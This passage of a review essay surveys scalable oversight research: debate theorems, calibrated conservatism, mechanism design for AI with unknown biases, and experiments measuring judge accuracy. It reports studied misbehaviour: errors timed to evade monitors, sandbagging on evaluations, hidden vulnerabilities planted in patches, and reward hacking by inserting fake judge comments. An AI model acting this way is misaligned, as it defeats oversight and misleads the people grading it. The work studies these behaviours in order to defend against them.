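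For the second claim to hold, debate must give nearly the same answers as a complete examination by human judges, and that examination must be right. It might not be, for example if a term changes meaning between sub-claims. Cross-examination can catch this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it. The sketch also uses a model to imitate the human judges, so the model's errors add to theirs. Random errors are expected to average out during training, so that only systematic ones matter. Lechner and colleagues' results suggest that even a few systematic errors could matter a great deal.

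Continued training supports the third claim by putting every action through debate and updating the system at regular intervals. The total loss then has two parts. The loss from changing conditions grows with the square root of the number of actions, so 100 times as many actions make it ten times as large. The loss from the remaining error rate grows in direct proportion to the number of actions. Both parts also scale with the most harm a single action can do, so the argument works only if that harm is small.

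A correct verdict also doesn't determine which correct arguments the system presents. Buhl and colleagues note that debates about whether a paper is true may miss claims that are true but subtly misleading.

### A small error rate over many uses

The fourth claim depends on how many errors it takes to cause serious harm. If a system errs in 0.1% of uses and the errors are independent, it has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of making no errors in 1,000 uses. If a single error would be a catastrophe, this system is far too dangerous. To have a 99% chance of making no errors in 1,000 uses, its error rate would have to be about one in 100,000.

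The same system may be acceptable if harm requires several errors in one run. The chance of at least five errors in 1,000 actions is about 0.4%, and of at least ten, about one in nine million. This is why Buhl and colleagues restrict their argument to low-stakes settings, where sabotage takes many bad actions and developers reset the system before those actions can accumulate.

That calculation depends heavily on the errors being independent. Over 1,000 runs of 1,000 actions each, an error rate of 0.1% allows 1,000 errors. If they are independent, the chance that at least one run contains ten or more is about one in 9,000. A system that chose when to err could put ten errors into each of 100 runs and still have the same average. Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument fails if separate runs can coordinate, and they mention that copies of one system might do so without communicating.

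In high-stakes settings, the third and fourth claims fail. One suggestion is to have the system propose and debate many candidate actions before it carries one out. This is expected to help with the third claim but not to fully repair the fourth.

### Holding harm to a chosen rate

Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* also acts before the system does, and it guarantees a limit on the rate of harm without assuming that training reached an equilibrium. The agent scores each possible action by how useful it seems. Several weaker overseers score the same actions, and the method adds up how far their scores differ from those for a safe default, such as doing nothing. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

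usefulness − λ × total difference,

where λ sets how cautious the agent is. After each action, λ rises if the action was harmful and falls if it was not. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. One harmful action therefore cancels 19 harmless ones, and λ stays level when exactly 5% of actions are harmful.

The guarantee holds because λ cannot rise much past a certain level. Once it reaches that level, the agent always chooses the default, which is harmless by assumption. Because λ tracks the number of harmful actions beyond the target, that number is limited too. If λ starts at 0 and the agent always chooses the default once λ reaches 3, there can be at most 11 excess harmful actions. That is 11 percentage points over 100 actions and 1.1 over 1,000. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an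 adversary picks. If reports of harm arrive up to D steps late, the limit on excess harmful actions rises by D.

This was tested on 300 real programming tasks from SWE-bench Lite. For each task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. Half the time, on average, it was instructed to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough patch. The lowest-effort patch was the default. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each patch, and each copy saw only four random files from the project.

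| Target rate | Vulnerable patches chosen | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| **Always the default** | 0% | 12.0% |
| **1%** | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| **5%** | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| **10%** | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| **20%** | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| **No oversight** | 55.0% | 29.0% |

Another test used a text adventure game from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which labels unethical choices. With targets of 5%, 10% and 15%, the measured rates of unethical choices were 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%, compared with 21.5% without oversight. Caution lowered the agent's score much less in this game, and at the 15% target the agent scored about as well as it did without oversight.

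The measured rates are close to the targets, but the programming results are little evidence that the overseers can spot vulnerabilities. A developer could also reach a rate of 5% by ignoring the overseers and choosing the most thorough patch for a random 9% of tasks and the default for the rest. That would solve about 13.5% of the tasks, compared with 14.3% for the method, a difference of two or three tasks. The guarantee holds even with poor overseers because the agent can always use the default.

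The method also requires knowing whether each action was harmful. The researchers knew where the vulnerabilities were because they had asked for them, but in most scalable oversight problems people cannot tell which actions are harmful. A long-run rate is also the wrong target for rare catastrophes, as *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* acknowledges. At the 5% target, the agent still submitted 15 vulnerable patches.

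### When the AI's preferences are unknown

The debate theorems assume that each debater tries to win. A system with other aims might hide its abilities during evaluation or hold back in the game. Economists study similar problems in mechanism design, where they look for rules that lead people with private information to act as the designer wants. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies this approach to AI systems whose preferences and capabilities are both unknown.

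In their model, a capable system can deliberately fail a test, but an incapable one cannot fake a pass. They prove that the designer need only consider rules under which every system does best by reporting its type honestly and then following instructions. These rules must also deter a system from misreporting its type and then disobeying.

In the main examples, the right action is a number θ that only the AI observes. The human's loss is the squared distance between the action and θ, while the AI prefers θ + b, where b is its bias. A developer tests the system and then decides which actions to permit. If more capable systems are less biased, she gives them more freedom, so they have no reason to hide their abilities, and she can do as well as if she knew everything about the system. If more capable systems are more biased, testing gives her nothing she can use. She would like to restrict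 the capable systems, so they would pretend to be weak, and the best she can do is set the same permissions for all systems.

Rewards can do more than permissions. Suppose the right action is 10 and the AI's bias is 3, so it would choose 13. If it loses 6 points for each unit it raises its action, its best choice becomes 10. The same penalty works for every θ, so whoever sets it needs to know only the bias. A weaker AI that monitors the stronger one might be able to detect that bias, but it may have a bias of its own. If the monitor's bias is 1 and it can choose any penalty, it would set the penalty at 4, and the stronger AI would choose 11. Bergemann and colleagues show that the designer can limit the monitor to a set of reward schedules from which it always picks one that leads to the human's preferred action. The designer doesn't need to know either bias to do this.

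With several AI systems, she can also ask each what it believes about the others and reward accurate reports. In theory, this can bring about any outcome if the systems have distinct beliefs about one another and rewards are free and unlimited. The paper presents it as a benchmark rather than a practical design.

These results rely on the AI weighing the designer's rewards against its own preferences and choosing whatever gives the highest total. Bergemann and colleagues say they don't know what a language model's preferences are, and suggest that "preferences" may be only a convenient description of coherent behaviour. They expect commercial pressure to make future systems more coherent. If a system's choices change with the wording of a request, it has no fixed bias that a reward schedule could cancel.

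## Measured outcomes with language models

Researchers can measure counterparts to some of the probabilities in the theorems. They take questions with known answers, have language models argue about them in front of a weaker judge, and count how often the judge chooses the correct answer.

### Accuracy and incentive

The simplest measure is a win rate, the share of debates in which the judge sides with a given debater. Judge accuracy is the share of questions the judge gets right. When two debaters defend opposite answers, accuracy equals the win rate of the debater with the right answer. In consultancy, accuracy also depends on how often the consultant argues for the wrong answer.

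Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that accuracy is the wrong target for a protocol meant to make AI systems honest. They propose using the agent score difference instead. They run the protocol once with an agent arguing for the true answer and once with an agent arguing for the false one, and record how strongly the judge believes the agent each time. If the judge believes the truthful agent with probability 0.8 and the lying agent with probability 0.6, the difference is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities needn't add up to 1 because they come from separate runs.

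A judge's accuracy can rise while the agent's incentive to tell the truth disappears. Suppose a judge working alone is right on 70% of questions and always gives her preferred answer a probability of 0.8. An agent that scores higher the more she agrees with it then scores 0.55 more on average by telling the truth than by lying. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so if it were the agent and she believed whatever it told her, her accuracy on those problems would exceed 90%. But a lie would then score as well as the truth, so the score difference would be zero.

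The incentive can also improve without a change in accuracy. If the judge's beliefs are 0.8 and 0.6, she sides with the agent in both runs, so she is right half the time if the agent lies half the time. A protocol that moved these beliefs to 0.9 and 0.55 would raise the score difference to 0.49 but leave her accuracy at 50%.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Their version of it is twice the difference between the two beliefs, so it runs from −2 to 2. Debate scored about 1.4 and the judge alone 1.24, so debate raised the judge's average probability for the right answer from about 81% to 85%. A single argument that the judge could not question scored 1.23. Consultancy, where the judge could ask questions, scored 0.28 to 0.37, apparently because the conversation gave the consultant more chances to mislead. The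 liars were ordinary models told to lie, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might lie better.

### From pixels to nine sets of questions

Language models were too weak to debate in 2018, as Quanta Magazine recounts, so Irving and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that was shown only a few pixels of each picture. It identified the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters claimed different digits and took turns choosing pixels to reveal. With four pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. The debaters could not lie about the pixels they revealed.

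In experiments with text, the debaters read a long story, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Two experiments in 2022 with short debates between people found no significant benefit. In 2023, Michael and colleagues ran longer debates between people, and judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% in consultancy. Zhang and colleagues point out that many of the errors in consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Debates between copies of GPT-4 did not help. Khan, Hughes and colleagues reported better results with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024): AI judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help.

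A judge who cannot see the story gains a great deal just from reading quotations, whether or not the debate helps her reason. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues therefore tested nine tasks with 128 questions each, including six in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

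Debate did less well when compared with a judge who answered the question alone. On the three reading tasks, a judge who saw a debate did better than one who hadn't seen the text, but a judge who read the text did best. On the five text tasks without hidden information, GPT-3.5 judged slightly better with a debate than without one (p = 0.037), and the difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro was not statistically significant (p = 0.1). The weakest judge did worse with a debate, and so did the strongest, which was the same model as the debaters.

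Debate looked better when the model could choose its own answer. In open consultancy, the judge was about as convinced by the model's wrong choices as by its right ones. An opponent helped the judge catch many more of the wrong choices, but made the judge somewhat less accurate when the model was right.

Kenton and colleagues also gave each of five debaters one Elo rating for arguing the right answer and another for arguing the wrong one. All five had a higher rating for arguing the right answer. This is fairly direct evidence that honesty has an advantage, although developers had already trained these models to be honest, which may have made them worse at arguing for wrong answers.

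### Whether a critic improves the reward

What matters for training is whether the judge rewards the right answers. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this with 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A proposer wrote a solution, and a critic, which was the same model, stated whether it agreed and why. After some rebuttals, a weaker judge labelled the solution correct or incorrect. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The judge always saw the whole problem, and nobody had to defend an answer they thought was wrong. The researchers added mathematics problems a month later in *When does debate help a weak judge?*

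They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. If 60.8% of solutions are correct and a judge approves all of them, its accuracy is 60.8% but its macro-F1 is only 0.378. The scores were:

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
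| **Code** | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| **Code** | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| **Code** | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| **Logic** | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| **Logic** | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| **Mathematics** | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
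| **Mathematics** | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| **Mathematics** | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate did significantly better than consultancy in five of the eight rows. In those rows it also raised ordinary accuracy, by about 11 percentage points on logic, 7.6 on code, and 2.5 and 5.0 on mathematics. But the mathematics result for gpt-oss disappears if we compare debate with a judge who saw only the solution, because consultancy had worsened the judge's performance and the critic only reversed that drop. Debate beats showing the judge the solution alone by at least four points in only four rows.

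Where debate worked, it usually made the judge approve fewer wrong solutions. On code, one critique made the Qwen3.5-35B judge 35 percentage points less likely to approve a wrong solution and 1.8 points more likely to approve a right one. The larger Qwen model solved 73.7% of the 976 problems by itself, which leaves 257 wrong solutions. With a 35-point drop, training with the critic would reward about 90 fewer of them. The Opus judge instead rejected too many right solutions, and the critique made it 33 points more likely to approve them.

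Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the two code pairings where debate failed, neither condition held. The gpt-oss judge verified solutions in 67–82% of the sampled correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Because both conditions failed in the same two pairings, the experiment can't show which matters more.

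On code, the researchers also replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the debaters' own, larger model. Consultancy then scored 0.805 and debate 0.837, so the gap shrank from 14 points to 3. Debate had brought the smaller judge up to about the level of the larger one. Giving the smaller judge simpler instructions also cut debate's advantage to about 7 points.

These gains may have come from the judge deferring to the critic. On code, the smaller Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of this difference arises because critics make mistakes on harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was often just adopting the critic's opinion. That works while the critic is honest and better informed, but it would be dangerous with a deceptive critic. The theorems also assume that the judge can settle a dispute without trusting either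 side.

A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that a critic who is free to agree is closer to a grading aid than to an adversary. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debates were not adversarial. The commenter also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate just because consultancy makes judges approve more often. Elasky and colleagues calculated that random verdicts with the same approval rates would differ by about one point on code, far less than the 14 points they observed.

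In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) test a protocol that is further from debate. Two models that disagree look for the exact point of dispute, and either may adopt the other's answer. On expert-level questions, weak judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after standard debate. The tests covered only questions where the models disagreed and at least one was right, and Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are generally reliable. The result is therefore good evidence about accuracy but provides little evidence about incentives. Two dishonest models could agree on a false answer, and the judge would probably accept it.

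### Training against the judge

Most of these experiments instructed models to debate but did not train them to do so. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model to win debates about stories hidden from the judge, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. They found no such improvement when they trained consultants. They had also trained the judge to give realistic probabilities. In an earlier experiment, the judge had believed its consultant about 90% of the time, according to Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*.

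The strongest evidence about training comes from Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge by inserting comments written to look like the judge's own. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

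With a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded true answers directly. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the latter two. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. A developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that works only if training stops at the right moment is of little use.

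However, the critic did not become honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward when the judge rejected them, so it learned to object almost every time. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote at great length and won nearly every debate. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training teaches players to fool the judge by default unless developers restrict them. They report that a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues also raised accuracy while its critic learned to win with spurious objections.

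When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, a critique made the judge more reliable, and letting the proposer reply made it more reliable still. With the reply, the proposer became nearly as accurate as it had been under the stronger judge with only a critique. But the critic now often invented quotations from the solution.

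Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied the same question without training, by building a small part of the game tree. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, or about 52,500 messages per question. A weak judge scored the finished debates, and the researchers worked backwards from the scores to find how players of different skill would do. A player who draws ten of the 50 solutions at random and keeps the highest-scoring one gets the best of the 50 about 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a player who draws only one.

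On programming questions, a proposer that selected its solutions this way won more often but was right less often. Adding a critic reversed the drop in accuracy. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further on programming questions and logic puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs. Letting the critic select its best critiques made no detectable difference, which is surprising if debate works because the players compete. The sample is small, though, and the proposer may not have been skilled enough to need a better critic.

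### Human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports the largest recent test with people, with 507 participants. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, each with three turns of up to 100 words. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while accuracy with consultancy stayed about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The two groups' final accuracies differ by only 9 points, with about 100 people in each group, so the improvement within the debate group is better evidence than the comparison with consultancy.

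Combining verdicts helped more. When small groups read a debate and then voted, with more weight given to confident members' votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate afterwards did not raise accuracy further. People who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone.

AI judges of the same debates did not benefit reliably. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72% to 48%, about what guessing would give. Developers want AI judges because people are slow and expensive, but debate with a poorly chosen judge could be worse than no help.

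### Assumptions that remain untested

Extra rounds rarely changed the outcome in these experiments. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that cutting debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect. In the pairings where Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94–99% of the time. In the theorems, however, extra rounds let a limited judge decide harder questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that their school mathematics problems were too simple to need extra rounds. Most of the evidence so far is about a game of two moves, a solution and a criticism.

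Nobody has shown that the players were close to optimal. In the 2026 training run, later versions of each player stopped doing consistently better against a fixed opponent after about 40% of training, which suggests that learning had levelled off. However, when Kenton and colleagues trained the critic on true labels, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately but was much slower to learn to convince the judge of the truth, even when rewarded for it. An honest Bob who knows the answer but can't convince the judge of it doesn't meet the conditions of the soundness theorems.

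Of these experiments, only Guan and Hou's small training test had debaters split a claim into a tree of sub-claims. The experiments therefore provide no estimate of how stable real arguments are or how often a long recursive debate reaches a false step. Elasky and colleagues say the problem of obfuscated arguments does not directly apply to their protocol.

Small samples are one reason follow-up experiments may be, in Irving's words, "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". In the two code pairings where debate failed, Elasky and colleagues could reliably have detected only changes of about 3 to 5 points or more. If obfuscated arguments lowered the score by 2 points, even an experiment with nearly 1,000 problems would probably miss the effect.

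More questions alone would not be enough, because researchers can't tell from a wrong verdict whether the honest side failed to find the flaw or found it and failed to convince the judge. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides solutions to difficult problems, with errors that experts have marked, so researchers can check whether a critic identified a real one. Marked errors alone don't test for obfuscation, though, and Irving hopes to see more datasets that do and more experiments with human participants.
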